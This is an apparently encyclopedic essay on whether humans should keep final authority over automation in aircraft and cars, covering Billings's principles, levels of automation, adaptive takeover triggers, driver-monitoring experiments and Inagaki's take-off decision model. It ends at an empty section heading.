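# Human-centred and adaptive automation: should a human always have the final say?

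## The rule that a human must have the final say

Human-centred automation is an approach to designing partly automated machines, such as aircraft and cars, in which the human operator stays in command and has final authority, meaning that the operator's decision stands when human and machine disagree. The approach developed in aviation during the 1980s and early 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying an airliner, and engineers later applied it to cars. Adaptive automation can conflict with this approach because it moves tasks between human and machine during operation as the situation or the human's state changes, and in some designs the machine does so without a human order. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued that safety sometimes requires the machine to do this, even where it breaks the rule that the human has final authority.

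Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes a man driving fast on a dark night. A computer in his car alerts him to slow down because there is an obstacle ahead. The driver sees nothing, wonders whether the alert is false, and does not brake. If the obstacle is real, the outcome depends on which kind of support the car's designers chose. In support by warning, the machine alerts the human to the problem and leaves the action to them. In support by action, the machine performs the missing action itself, here by braking. Braking could prevent the crash, but it would also take the decision away from the driver, who has the final say under the human-centred rule.

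### Billings's principles

The fullest early statement of the rule is the work of Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, wrote for cockpit designers, for the airlines that buy aircraft and for the pilots who fly them. He took it as an axiom of civil aviation that the human operator bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and he drew seven principles from it:

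- The human operator must be in command.
- To command effectively, the operator must be involved, either by controlling the aircraft directly or by managing the people and machines that do.
- To be involved, the operator needs a continuing flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
- The operator must be able to monitor the automated systems, because they are fallible.
- The automated systems must be predictable, so that the operator can recognise a departure from their normal behaviour.
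- The automated systems must also be able to monitor the operator, because humans are fallible too.
- Human and machine must each have knowledge of the other's intent, since a monitor that does not know the plan cannot recognise a deviation from it.

Billings wrote "in command" here. The phrase "final authority" appears in a version that Inagaki quotes: "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". Inagaki credits this version to two works. The first is a chapter by David Woods, a specialist in human-machine systems, in Norman and Orlady's *Flight deck automation* (1989), the proceedings of a NASA workshop with regulators and industry. The second is Billings's 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*, which expanded his NASA papers, including the 1991 memorandum and *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996).

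The two wordings differ slightly. A commander can delegate, and Billings accepted that pilots already delegated nearly all tactical control to the machine. Final authority concerns who prevails when the machine's actions conflict with the commander's intentions. Billings addressed such conflicts in his detailed guidelines, where he told designers to limit the authority of control automation and never to let it become "insubordinate". He also asked them to let pilots override an aircraft's normal operating limits unless there were "truly compelling reasons" to prevent it. The rule therefore had an exception from the start, although Billings did not specify which reasons would qualify.

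### The reasons for the rule

Billings's reasoning starts with responsibility. American aviation regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority because they also make that pilot answerable for the flight. Sidney Dekker, a professor who writes on safety, recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* that Billings applied the same idea to air traffic control, saying that nobody can hold controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority. The Convention on Road Traffic similarly expects a driver to be able to control the vehicle. However, this argument does not establish that a human must be in command, because it ties authority to responsibility without settling who must hold them. If a manufacturer agreed to answer for an emergency braking decision, the same reasoning would let the manufacturer's machine make it.

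Another reason for the rule is that designers cannot foresee everything that may happen during a system's lifetime. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, explains that this is why so many systems remain only partly automatic, with operators having to complete the design by adapting it to events nobody planned for. Billings pointed to two United Airlines failures in 1989, a DC-10's engine at Sioux City and a 747's cargo door, and to a report from a crew who had to bank a wide-body airliner abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. He argued that humans can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies from past experience, whereas computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains.

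That comparison was a judgement about the computers of 1991, and it weakens as machines improve. It is also weaker for events that designers foresaw. Designers build obstacle detectors for events such as an obstacle on a dark road, and the driver's ability to improvise adds little in the two or three seconds available. A case for human command that rests on unforeseen situations therefore allows the machine to act in narrow emergencies that its designers foresaw, provided that it can distinguish them from unforeseen ones.

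Automation can also fail. Billings stressed that digital devices fail unpredictably, with effects that are also hard to predict. He concluded that automation must never put an aircraft into a condition that the crew could not manage if the automation then failed. One of his examples was an electronic engine controller that the crew could not lock out and that cut an engine to idle when it detected excessive speed, whether or not the other engines were running. The danger persists in newer aircraft. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues trace two fatal crashes to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS, flight-control software meant to make the new aircraft handle like its predecessor.

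Not every machine failure is a reason to give humans more control, however. Before a Northwest MD-82 crashed at Detroit and a Delta 727 crashed at Dallas, devices that should have warned the crews of a wrongly configured aircraft did not work. The crews were already in command, but they had apparently not made the checks that their procedures required. Billings suspected that after years of dependable warnings, pilots had come to rely on a backup as their main defence.

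### Automation surprises

The last main reason concerns operators who do not understand what their machine is doing. Human-factors researchers call this an automation surprise. Inagaki names three possible causes: the operator uses the automation differently from how its designers assumed, does not understand what it is set to achieve, or assesses the situation differently from the automation. Surprised operators ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

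Inagaki discusses three Airbus crashes that show how this happens. Near Strasbourg in 1992, a pilot wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. He had not pressed the button that selects the angle mode, so the computer read his setting as 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. The crew did not notice until the aircraft was about to hit the mountains.

In 1994, a test crew at Toulouse switched on the autopilot six seconds after take-off, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet. The autopilot calculated its levelling-off manoeuvre while both engines were at full power and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute. Two seconds after switching it on, the crew reduced the left engine to idle to simulate a failure. The aircraft could now climb at only 2,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the climb rate it had already calculated. It had no pitch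 limit in that mode. The nose reached 31.6 degrees before the captain disconnected the autopilot, too late to recover.

At Nagoya, also in 1994, a pilot on approach unintentionally selected the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. Still meaning to land, he pushed the nose down. The autopilot countered his push with the stabiliser, as it would a disturbance, so he pushed harder, until the aircraft stalled. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a report by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, puts the death toll at 264 and lists the conflicting actions of crew and autopilot among the contributing factors.

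These accidents are often the first evidence cited for human authority, but they fit Billings's other principles better than his first. No rule stopped the crews from switching off the autopilot, and at Toulouse the captain did so. At Nagoya the pilot knew which mode was active but did not follow the procedure for cancelling it. The crews lacked information, a system whose behaviour they could predict, or a workable way to use their authority to control the aircraft. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report on progress in human-centred automation, accordingly focuses on such surprises.

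Automation is likely to surprise drivers more often than pilots, because few drivers are trained in their cars' systems. Inagaki gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap to the vehicle in front. When a version built for low speeds stops detecting that vehicle, designers can have it stay active or switch to standby. Either choice will surprise some drivers, and he finds no clear answer about which is better.

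### Dividing the work

Designers must decide whether a human or a machine performs a task before they can ask who has the final say over it. Engineers call this decision function allocation, and Inagaki calls it more an art than a science. He distinguishes three traditional methods. In comparison allocation, designers compare human and machine abilities for each function and assign it to whichever performs it better. In leftover allocation, they automate everything they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human. In economic allocation, they choose the cheapest split, leaving a function with the operator if automating it would cost more than it saves.

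The leftover method can give a person an arbitrary set of tasks, with little regard for whether they form a job that anyone can do well. It also ignores a question raised early by Wiener and Curry (1980) in *Flight-Deck Automation*, which is whether engineers who can automate a function should do so. Economic allocation ignores this question too, because it treats the operator as another component with a price. Comparison allocation takes human abilities into account but assumes that they don't change.

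All three methods produce a fixed division of tasks, but conditions change. A driver who steers better than the machine at the start of a journey may steer worse after five hours. One who judges a traffic scene better than any computer when there is time to look may do worse with two seconds left. The designer therefore has to decide when each party performs a function as well as who performs it, which leads to adaptive automation, where tasks can move between human and machine during operation. In adaptable automation, tasks can also move, but only the human decides when, which is consistent with the human-centred rule. Adaptive automation conflicts with that rule if the machine can order the change itself.

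By the middle of the 1990s even sympathetic engineers had doubts about the rule. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work on supervising machines shaped the field, asked in *Human centered automation* (1995) whether the term was an oxymoron or common sense. He observed that the idea was fashionable but that its precise meaning was "not well or commonly understood", and he questioned how well humans monitor automation and serve as its backup. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, go further and list an objection to each familiar principle. The objection to keeping the human in the control loop is that humans can handle only control tasks with a bandwidth below one hertz, roughly one correction cycle per second. Final human authority is described as not always the safest way, because in many systems the human is not to be trusted.

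### Levels of automation

Sheridan also devised the usual scale for describing how much a machine does on its own. It has ten levels of automation, and he first published it with William Verplank in 1978. Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added a level between the sixth and the seventh in 1997. The table follows the expanded version that Inagaki prints, with a last column added to show the human's part.

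| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Following the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Saying yes |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human objects within a limited time | Saying no in time |
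| 6.5 | Acts as it announces the action | Knowing what is happening |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human | Perhaps nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Nothing |

The human has the final say up to level 6, but not from level 6.5 upwards. Up to level 5, nothing happens without a human act or approval. At level 6, the machine may act by itself unless a human objects in time. Inagaki, Itoh and Moray wanted level 6.5 for emergencies in which safety requires immediate automatic action. Waiting for a veto would delay that action, while acting first and explaining later, as at level 7, risks an automation surprise. At level 6.5, the machine therefore tells the human what it is about to do, then acts without allowing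 a veto.

In the earlier example of the driver on the dark road, the car at level 4 sounds its alert and does no more. At level 5 it would offer to brake and wait for his approval, which he is unlikely to give if he suspects a false alarm. At level 6 it would sound the alert and brake if he did not respond within a set time. At level 6.5 it would brake as the alert sounded. A driver who has failed to respond can look the same from outside as one who has decided not to brake. A level 6 system brakes for the first and obeys the second, provided he has a way to veto the braking and enough time to use it. When a collision is only a few seconds away, he may not be able to use the veto in practice.

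The question of who has authority also arises when a machine hands a task back to a human. Inagaki imagines a driver using a lane-keeping system, which helps to hold the car in the centre of its lane. The computer infers from the force on the steering wheel that the driver has not been steering actively for a while. He may be drowsy or may rely too much on the system, and the designers want him to resume steering. At level 4, the system tells him that he seems bored, and he may ignore the message or sleep through it. At level 5, it asks whether he would like to steer, and it can do nothing further unless he answers. At level 6, it announces that it will hand over in a few seconds, and he must take over if he is too slow to refuse. At level 7, it tells him that it has just handed over, which may alarm him if he was not ready. At level 8 or above, it hands over without telling him, so he believes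 that it is still steering until the car drifts towards the lane boundary.

Some researchers think such scales have had too much influence. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the levels predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex systems. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to putting human control and machine autonomy at opposite ends of one scale, where more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and asks designers to aim high on both. His point is strongest when applied to a whole machine, since a car can brake at level 6.5, warn of lane departures at level 4 and leave the choice of route to the driver. The scale remains useful for a single action at a single moment, because choosing a level requires the designer to specify whether a human can veto the action. However, it has no separate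 level for an action that the machine starts without permission and the human can then cancel.

### Trading, sharing and situation awareness

Trading of authority means passing responsibility for a task from human to machine or back, so that only one of them holds it at a time. The driver on the dark road has authority over the brakes until the car applies them for him, and it may pass back to him once the danger is over. The trigger for a trade can be an event, such as a detected obstacle, or a measurement of the driver, such as a loose grip on the steering wheel.

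In shared control, human and machine act on the same task at the same time, and neither hands it over to the other. For example, a driver turns the wheel gently to the left while a motor in the steering column applies a small force to the right, towards the centre of the lane, and the car follows the sum of the two. Which of them has final authority depends largely on whether the driver can overpower the motor. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) debates shared and traded control in terms of the pitfalls of automation.

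Both depend on situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on. Researchers commonly follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In an example from Inagaki, a driver is following another car with adaptive cruise control switched on. The car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the cruise control can brake at no more than 2.5. Noticing the brake lights is the first level, realising that the car ahead is slowing harder than the cruise control can match is the second, and foreseeing the collision is the third. If both cars start at the same speed and brake at the same instant, at these rates the gap shrinks by about 16 metres in three seconds. A driver can notice the lights without reaching the other two levels, especially if the cruise control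 has coped with every earlier slowdown.

Final authority can do harm when the human lacks situation awareness. In 1985 a Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its rightmost engine failed. The autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, but it did not clearly show how much it was compensating, and the crew were watching their falling airspeed. The captain then disconnected the autopilot, as the human-centred rule entitles a captain to do. As Inagaki recounts, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived until the captain regained control at 9,500 feet.

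Better displays are the obvious remedy and suit the human-centred approach. Inagaki asks for interfaces that let the human see what the automation is set to do, why, and where its abilities end, and that give the human and the automation the same picture of the situation. He doubts that this is always enough, because training and the time available to respond vary with the form of transport. Private drivers mostly lack the thorough, continual training that airline pilots receive. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system advises a pilot to climb or descend, the closest approach of the other aircraft is typically 15 to 35 seconds away, and the pilot should respond within 5 seconds. A ground-proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A collision warning in a car may leave only a few seconds. The rule that Billings wrote for professional crews therefore needs further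 argument before it can be applied to private drivers.

In 2006 Inagaki asked whether the human must be in command at all times and in every mode of transport. Billings's sixth principle requires the machine to monitor the human. Inagaki also asked whether a machine that detects the human acting wrongly or failing to act may only give a warning, or may correct the problem on its own.

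## How an adaptive system decides to take over

Before a machine can correct a human's mistake, it has to detect one. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake a slow vehicle. A car passes him in the next lane, and he starts to pull out behind it without noticing a faster car approaching from the rear. A system that is to prevent the collision has six steps to complete:

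1. It senses the situation. A rear-facing camera detects the faster car.
2. It senses the human. An eye tracker records the driver's glances at the side mirror, which suggest that he means to change lanes.
3. It compares what he is doing with what the situation requires, and finds that the lane change would put him in the other car's path.
4. It chooses a level of automation: a warning if he has time to react, direct action if he does not.
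5. It takes over authority, for example by making the steering wheel hard to turn.
6. It gives authority back once the faster car has gone by.

The system can go wrong at any of these steps. It may miss the faster car, misread the driver's glances, or step in when he has seen the car and is waiting for it to pass.

### What triggers a transfer

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a condition under which it changes who does what. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes triggers based on critical events, on measurements of the operator and on models of the operator. Designers can write any of them as an if-then rule, which a computer can in principle carry out without the operator's help. Researchers call a transfer of control machine-initiated when the machine decides on it and carries it out without a human order.

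A critical event is one that designers have identified in advance as likely to overload the operator. Detecting it requires no sensors on the operator, which makes it the simplest trigger to build. The American navy's Aegis combat system uses a small set of rules based on such events. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the weapon but the operator has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system defends the ship by itself, because the operator may not have time to complete the necessary actions.

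The weakness of this trigger is that it does not depend on how well the operator is coping. The same event may overwhelm one person and leave another in control, yet the machine takes the task from both. The machine can also act late. Some cars, for example, brake automatically once the driver's own braking is overdue. Inagaki argues that a system able to predict this delay could brake slightly earlier and get a better result, but it would need information about the driver.

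An adaptive system can decide when to take over by measuring the operator's workload or performance. William Rouse, an engineer who helped to develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, proposed moving tasks between operator and machine to keep the operator's workload near an optimum. Possible measures include heart rate and pupil size, which a system can record continuously even when the operator is only supervising. However, some operators may object to constant monitoring, and the sensors may react to trivial fluctuations. A drop in performance appears only after the operator has already needed help.

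An adaptive system can measure a driver's behaviour accurately and still misjudge his state. When the lane-keeping system described earlier detects little force on the steering wheel, it hands the steering back to the driver. Inagaki explains that this is meant to make the driver more alert by giving him more to do. It might work with a complacent driver, but a drowsy one may be unfit to steer. An attentive driver on a straight road may also apply little force, because the system is already keeping the car in its lane. The system cannot tell these drivers apart by the force on the wheel alone, so it needs further evidence, such as their eye movements, before it can choose a sensible response.

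Model-based triggers predict what the operator will do or how busy they will be. In one design, the computer compares the operator's actions with stored scripts. If no script fits, it looks for a plan that would explain the actions, and if it finds none, it treats them as possible errors. A prediction can give the system time to act before performance drops. However, good models are hard to build, and a sensible response that the model does not include will look like a mistake.

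In *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* (2008), Itoh describes a model that infers whether a truck driver intends to change lanes. It counts glances at the side mirror, treating one as a sign of weak intention, two or three as moderate, and four or more as strong. In simulator trials, the first signs of intention appeared about 20 seconds before the manoeuvre. A driver who never checks the mirror may need help most, but the model gives him the same score as a driver who doesn't want to change lanes. Itoh uses the traffic to distinguish between them. If a truck is closing on a slower vehicle that its driver would normally overtake, a lack of glances suggests inattention.

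### Three layers of assistance

Between 2004 and 2007, Inagaki led a Japanese government project that combined these ideas in an experimental driver assistance system with three layers. In the first layer, the system helps the driver perceive the situation. In the second, it compares the driver's behaviour and apparent intentions with the traffic, and warns the driver if they do not match. In the third, it acts on its own if the mismatch persists or too little time remains for the driver to respond.

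There is good reason to start with perception. Inagaki cites a 1979 American study of accident causes by Treat and colleagues, whose in-depth team identified recognition errors, such as inattention, as a definite cause in 41.4 per cent of cases and decision errors in 28.6 per cent. A driver who missed something may correct the mistake once he sees it, in which case the machine need not take over.

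Suppose a driver using adaptive cruise control assumes it will cope with any slowdown ahead and moves his feet well away from the pedals. Pressure sensors in the seat can detect this posture while the road is still calm, so the system can warn him then and keep automatic braking for a sudden stop by the car in front. When there is time for a warning, the system brakes automatically only as a last resort, but it can skip the warning when there is no time. How often it overrides drivers will depend on how long its designers think a driver needs to react.

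Japan's national Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which began in 1991, ranged from improving perception to automatic accident avoidance. Under its human-centred principles, systems should act in line with the driver's intent and allow the driver to override them. Inagaki notes an exception for highly time-critical systems, such as automatic braking just before a crash.

### Monitoring the driver's state

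Warnings and automatic action both depend on reading the driver correctly, which Itoh found difficult. To imitate a driver lost in thought, he and Inagaki asked people in a driving simulator to add numbers played through loudspeakers. Some participants then looked at each point for a shorter time, and others for longer. The same person could show the shorter pattern in congestion and the longer one on a quiet road.

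A single rule for all drivers would therefore misclassify many of them, so the researchers used opposite rules for the two groups. For the four participants whose results Itoh reports, the system detected between 59 and 88 per cent of distracted periods and gave false alarms in 5 to 17 per cent of attentive periods. Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false if drivers are usually attentive. For one participant, the detection rate was 75 per cent and the false-alarm rate was 9.4 per cent. If that driver was distracted for 5 per cent of the time, about 70 per cent of the alarms would be false. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and slowed their braking.

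Other sensors have different weaknesses. The tip of the nose cools when people think hard, but also when they are nervous. Blood flow in the ear can indicate mental workload, but Itoh's method needed 30 seconds of data. In one participant's tests, it took more than half a minute to detect about half of the distracted periods. That may be fast enough to adjust assistance on a long journey, but not to prevent a collision a few seconds away.

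Itoh had more success with the simpler question of whether a driver had moved. He favoured seat sensors over cameras, partly because of the cost of cameras and the privacy problems they raise. In tests with five students, the sensors detected every movement such as reaching for an object on the passenger seat, with between 6 and 24 false detections per person over 160 minutes. They were much less reliable at identifying which movement the driver was making, but knowing that the driver has moved out of position may be enough for a system to decide whether to prepare the brakes. Itoh concluded that detecting distracted thought requires a combination of measures, although he had not found the best way to combine them.

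More recent evidence also supports comparing operators with their own normal state. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) examines how well people resolve conflicts that automation has missed. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve such a conflict for each unit by which their workload exceeded their own baseline, and 1.40 times less likely for each unit of fatigue above baseline. Differences in workload between participants did not predict success, and neither these differences nor changes from a participant's own baseline workload predicted response speed. A trigger with the same workload threshold for everyone could therefore miss the changes that matter. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that giving the task to a machine when workload or fatigue rises would improve the outcome.

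### Choosing how far to intervene

After detecting a problem, the system has to choose a level of automation. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency at a nuclear power plant, in which he and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7. The crew and the automation completed the procedure fastest on average at level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto an action. The operator's mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operator. The best level therefore depended on whether the designers wanted to minimise completion time or mental workload.

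The decision to take over may also depend on the traffic. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested ten students in a moving simulator. The students drove at about 80 kilometres per hour while doing mental arithmetic meant to reduce their awareness of other vehicles. They drove first without support. They then drove with spoken warnings and with automatic action, in an order that varied between participants.

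In one scenario, the students had to leave a closed lane while a faster car approached in their blind spot. The automatic system cancelled their steering if they tried to move across. In another, a faster car cut in front of them and slowed sharply, and the automatic system applied the brakes. Each scenario contained two such hazards, which gave 20 encounters for each type of support.

| Hazard | Collisions without support | Collisions with a warning | Collisions with automatic action |
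|---|---|---|---|
| Faster car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cutting in and slowing | 7 | 2 | 0 |

In the blind-spot scenario, participants rated the two kinds of support as equally effective but found the cancelled steering significantly less acceptable (p = 0.018). Inagaki and Itoh therefore preferred the warning. When the other car cut in, acceptance did not differ significantly, and the researchers preferred automatic braking.

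The collision counts are weak evidence for choosing between a warning and automatic action, because they differ by only two in each scenario. All the drivers also drove without support first, so practice may explain some of the improvement with either kind of support. Judging by the ratings, drivers may object to automatic action in one situation and accept it in another. The experiment compared fixed levels and did not test a system that switches between them.

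### Letting the operator decide

Adaptable automation lets the operator, rather than the machine, decide when control changes hands. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued for it in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They wanted people to be able to delegate to a machine as a supervisor delegates to a capable subordinate, in as much or as little detail as the occasion requires. Their model was a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a "play", and the automation works out the steps within limits the operator has set. Operators who have given the order are more likely to know what the machine is doing, so it should surprise them less. But giving orders takes work, and Miller and Parasuraman accepted that relieving the operator of this work tends to make the machine less predictable.

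Rouse had made the opposing case in 1988, arguing that operators most need help when they are overloaded, which is also when they are least able to ask for it. He argued that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), Inagaki also concluded from a probabilistic analysis that it is unwise to insist on human control in every case. His analysis allowed for operators who distrust a warning or misunderstand the situation. Delegation partly answers Rouse because operators can give instructions in advance, when they are less busy, but only for situations they foresee.

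Experiments give some support to both sides. Most of the comparisons in Inagaki's 2003 review come from laboratory studies in which participants handled several tasks at once. Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) found that participants managed one task more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate another. Hilburn and colleagues (1993) found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation itself rather than prompting them for approval.

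Harris and colleagues found evidence for letting the machine decide when to switch on automation. In 1993 they reported that tired participants were less likely to switch it on when they should have. In 1994 they found that leaving the switching to operators could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. Both results fit Rouse's argument. Inagaki's review does not give the size of these effects, so it does not show whether they outweigh the advantages of letting operators choose.

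Operators may also choose whether to use automation for reasons other than need. In John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), people's trust in the automation, confidence in themselves and individual biases together explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in their use of three automatic controllers. An overconfident operator may therefore keep a task that the machine would do better.

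Operators can lose trust in a system that takes control on its own initiative. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that could change its own level and make decisions when time was short. Participants' trust fell when the automation made errors, and also when they disagreed with a correct decision. When the automation acted without letting them intervene, trust held up if it was completely reliable but tended to fall if it was highly reliable yet imperfect. Since real systems are imperfect, designers should expect some loss of trust and help operators understand why the machine acted.

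The two approaches also differ in who controls the number of switches. A machine with a sensitive trigger may pass a task back and forth repeatedly, which researchers call short cycling. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between human and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that excessively short cycles disrupted performance. Parasuraman and colleagues (1991) found both benefits and drawbacks, while Glenn and colleagues (1994) found faster reactions in one task and no harm to flight management. Designers can reduce short cycling by making the machine wait until workload has fallen well below the level that triggered the takeover before it hands the task back, but the machine may then keep the task for longer than the operator needs.

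A compromise is for the machine to detect that the operator needs help but let the operator decide whether to hand over the task. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (2024) describes software that researchers can use to study both approaches. When an operator's performance reaches a set threshold, the software can either take over a task or prompt the operator to switch on the automation. With a prompt, operators do not have to notice that they need help, but they still have to respond, and a driver who is asleep or has two seconds left may be unable to.

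## Inagaki's take-off analysis: when pilot or computer should decide

Professional pilots can also run out of time to respond to an alert. Inagaki's fullest analysis of this problem concerns an airliner accelerating along the runway when the crew receives an engine-failure alert. The pilot can stop on the runway, or take off on the remaining power and then make an emergency landing. The pilot should reject the take-off below V1, the take-off decision speed, but continue from V1 onwards, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the remaining runway.

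V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. To abort take-off, the pilot must have started to stop the aircraft by this speed, so a decision to stop made just before V1 may already be too late. Inagaki points out that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of a failed engine.

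Pilots rarely face this decision, but they sometimes get it wrong. According to statistics from the 1990s, they rejected about one take-off in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of these ended in an overrun accident or incident. In 58 per cent of these overruns, the pilot had rejected the take-off above V1. Some people in aviation therefore discussed automating the decision. In response, Inagaki proved within a probability model that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot (*Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions*, 2000).

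The proof built on his earlier work on large, complex systems that people supervise through computers. *Situation-adaptive degree of automation for system safety* (Inagaki, 1993) analysed emergencies in which the process keeps changing while operators decide whether to believe an alarm. An operator who doubts an alarm has time to check it if the process is deteriorating slowly, but if it is deteriorating quickly, checking may use up the time in which action would have helped. In his 1995 analysis, Inagaki therefore called for a new framework for human-centred automation, in which responsibility could move between human and computer as the situation changes. Take-off is a useful test of this idea because V1 sets a definite deadline.

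### The model

An alert in the model is either true or false. The pilot may judge it true, judge it false, or hesitate, unable to tell which. Inagaki gives hesitating pilots either a trustful policy, under which they assume the engine has failed, or a distrustful policy, under which they assume it is working.

A wrong or late decision can have three costly outcomes:

- The aircraft lifts off with a failed engine when it should have stopped. The crew then have to dump fuel to bring it down to its maximum landing weight and make an emergency landing.
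- The pilot stops although nothing is wrong with the engine.
- The pilot starts to stop after V1 and the aircraft overruns the runway.

Inagaki calculates expected loss by multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability, given that an alert has sounded, and adding the results. He compares the expected loss for an automated system, a pilot with the trustful policy and a pilot with the distrustful policy. Their ranking depends on when the alert sounds during the take-off run, which he divides into four phases.

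| Phase | When the alert comes | Who can start to stop by V1 | Order of expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot ≤ computer |
| 2 | Below V1 but near it | Computer, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; no fixed place for the computer |
| 3 | Almost at V1 | Computer only | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; no fixed place for the computer |
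| 4 | Almost at V1, too late for either | Nobody | Computer ≤ distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot |

According to these results, the pilot should decide at speeds far below V1, even though pilots may be slow or mistaken. The computer should decide when no pilot can begin stopping the aircraft in time. Between these extremes, the better choice depends on factors such as how reliable the alerts are and how often pilots hesitate.

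### A worked example

A simplified version of the model with invented numbers shows where these orderings come from. Suppose that 70 per cent of alerts are true, and that the loss is 1 for an unneeded stop, 2 for a take-off with a failed engine, and 100 for an overrun. If there is time to stop before V1, the computer treats the alert as true and stops the aircraft.

Well below V1, the computer's only mistake is to stop for a false alert. Since 30 per cent of alerts are false, its expected loss is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Pilots can do better by recognising some false alerts, but they may also dismiss true ones. Suppose they recognise 60 per cent of false alerts and dismiss 10 per cent of true ones, without hesitating. Their expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.12 from unneeded stops, plus 0.7 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.14 from take-offs with a failed engine. The total is 0.26, slightly less than the computer's.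 There is still enough runway to stop, so taking a moment to think does not cause an overrun.

Hesitation does more harm closer to V1. Suppose that pilots hesitate over 5 per cent of the alerts, true and false, that they would otherwise have accepted. Under the distrustful policy, they continue the take-off when they hesitate, and their expected loss rises to about 0.32. Under the trustful policy, they stop too late, and if every late stop causes an overrun, their expected loss is about 5.2. The distrustful policy is better because wrongly continuing leads to an emergency landing, whereas stopping late leads to an overrun. The computer's expected loss is still 0.30, which is higher than the 0.26 of pilots who never hesitate but lower than the loss under either policy when pilots do, so neither the pilot nor the computer is always the better choice.

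Just before V1, there is a short interval in which the computer can still stop the aircraft in time but no pilot can. Pilots should therefore continue every time, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.40. The computer stops every time, and its expected loss is only 0.30 if the loss from an unneeded stop is 1. However, an unneeded stop at high speed is more dangerous and harder on the brakes and tyres. If the loss from one is 5, the computer's expected loss rises to 1.50, slightly more than the pilots'. The pilots' advantage would disappear if they stopped late more than about once in a thousand alerts.

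When it is too late for anyone to stop by V1, the computer always continues, and its expected loss is 1.40. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because 70 per cent of the aircraft have a failed engine and must take off with it. A pilot who always continued would have the same expected loss, but a 5 per cent chance that the pilot stops raises it to 0.95 × 1.40 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.33.

Pilots might make this mistake because the alert came before V1. They know to stop for an engine failure below V1, but the aircraft passes that speed before they can act. Pilots with the trustful policy are at greater risk, because they stop when they hesitate as well as when they judge the alert to be true. Those with the distrustful policy continue when they hesitate, as the computer would.

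Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) summarise the result as a rule that the automation should have control if a human cannot respond effectively within the time available. They contrast this with a related analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), which considered only how accurately human and machine choose. On accuracy alone, a pilot who judges alerts better than the computer would seem to deserve authority throughout the take-off run. In Inagaki's model, better judgement may not be enough, because a correct decision to stop can become wrong while the pilot is carrying it out.

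### What the result depends on

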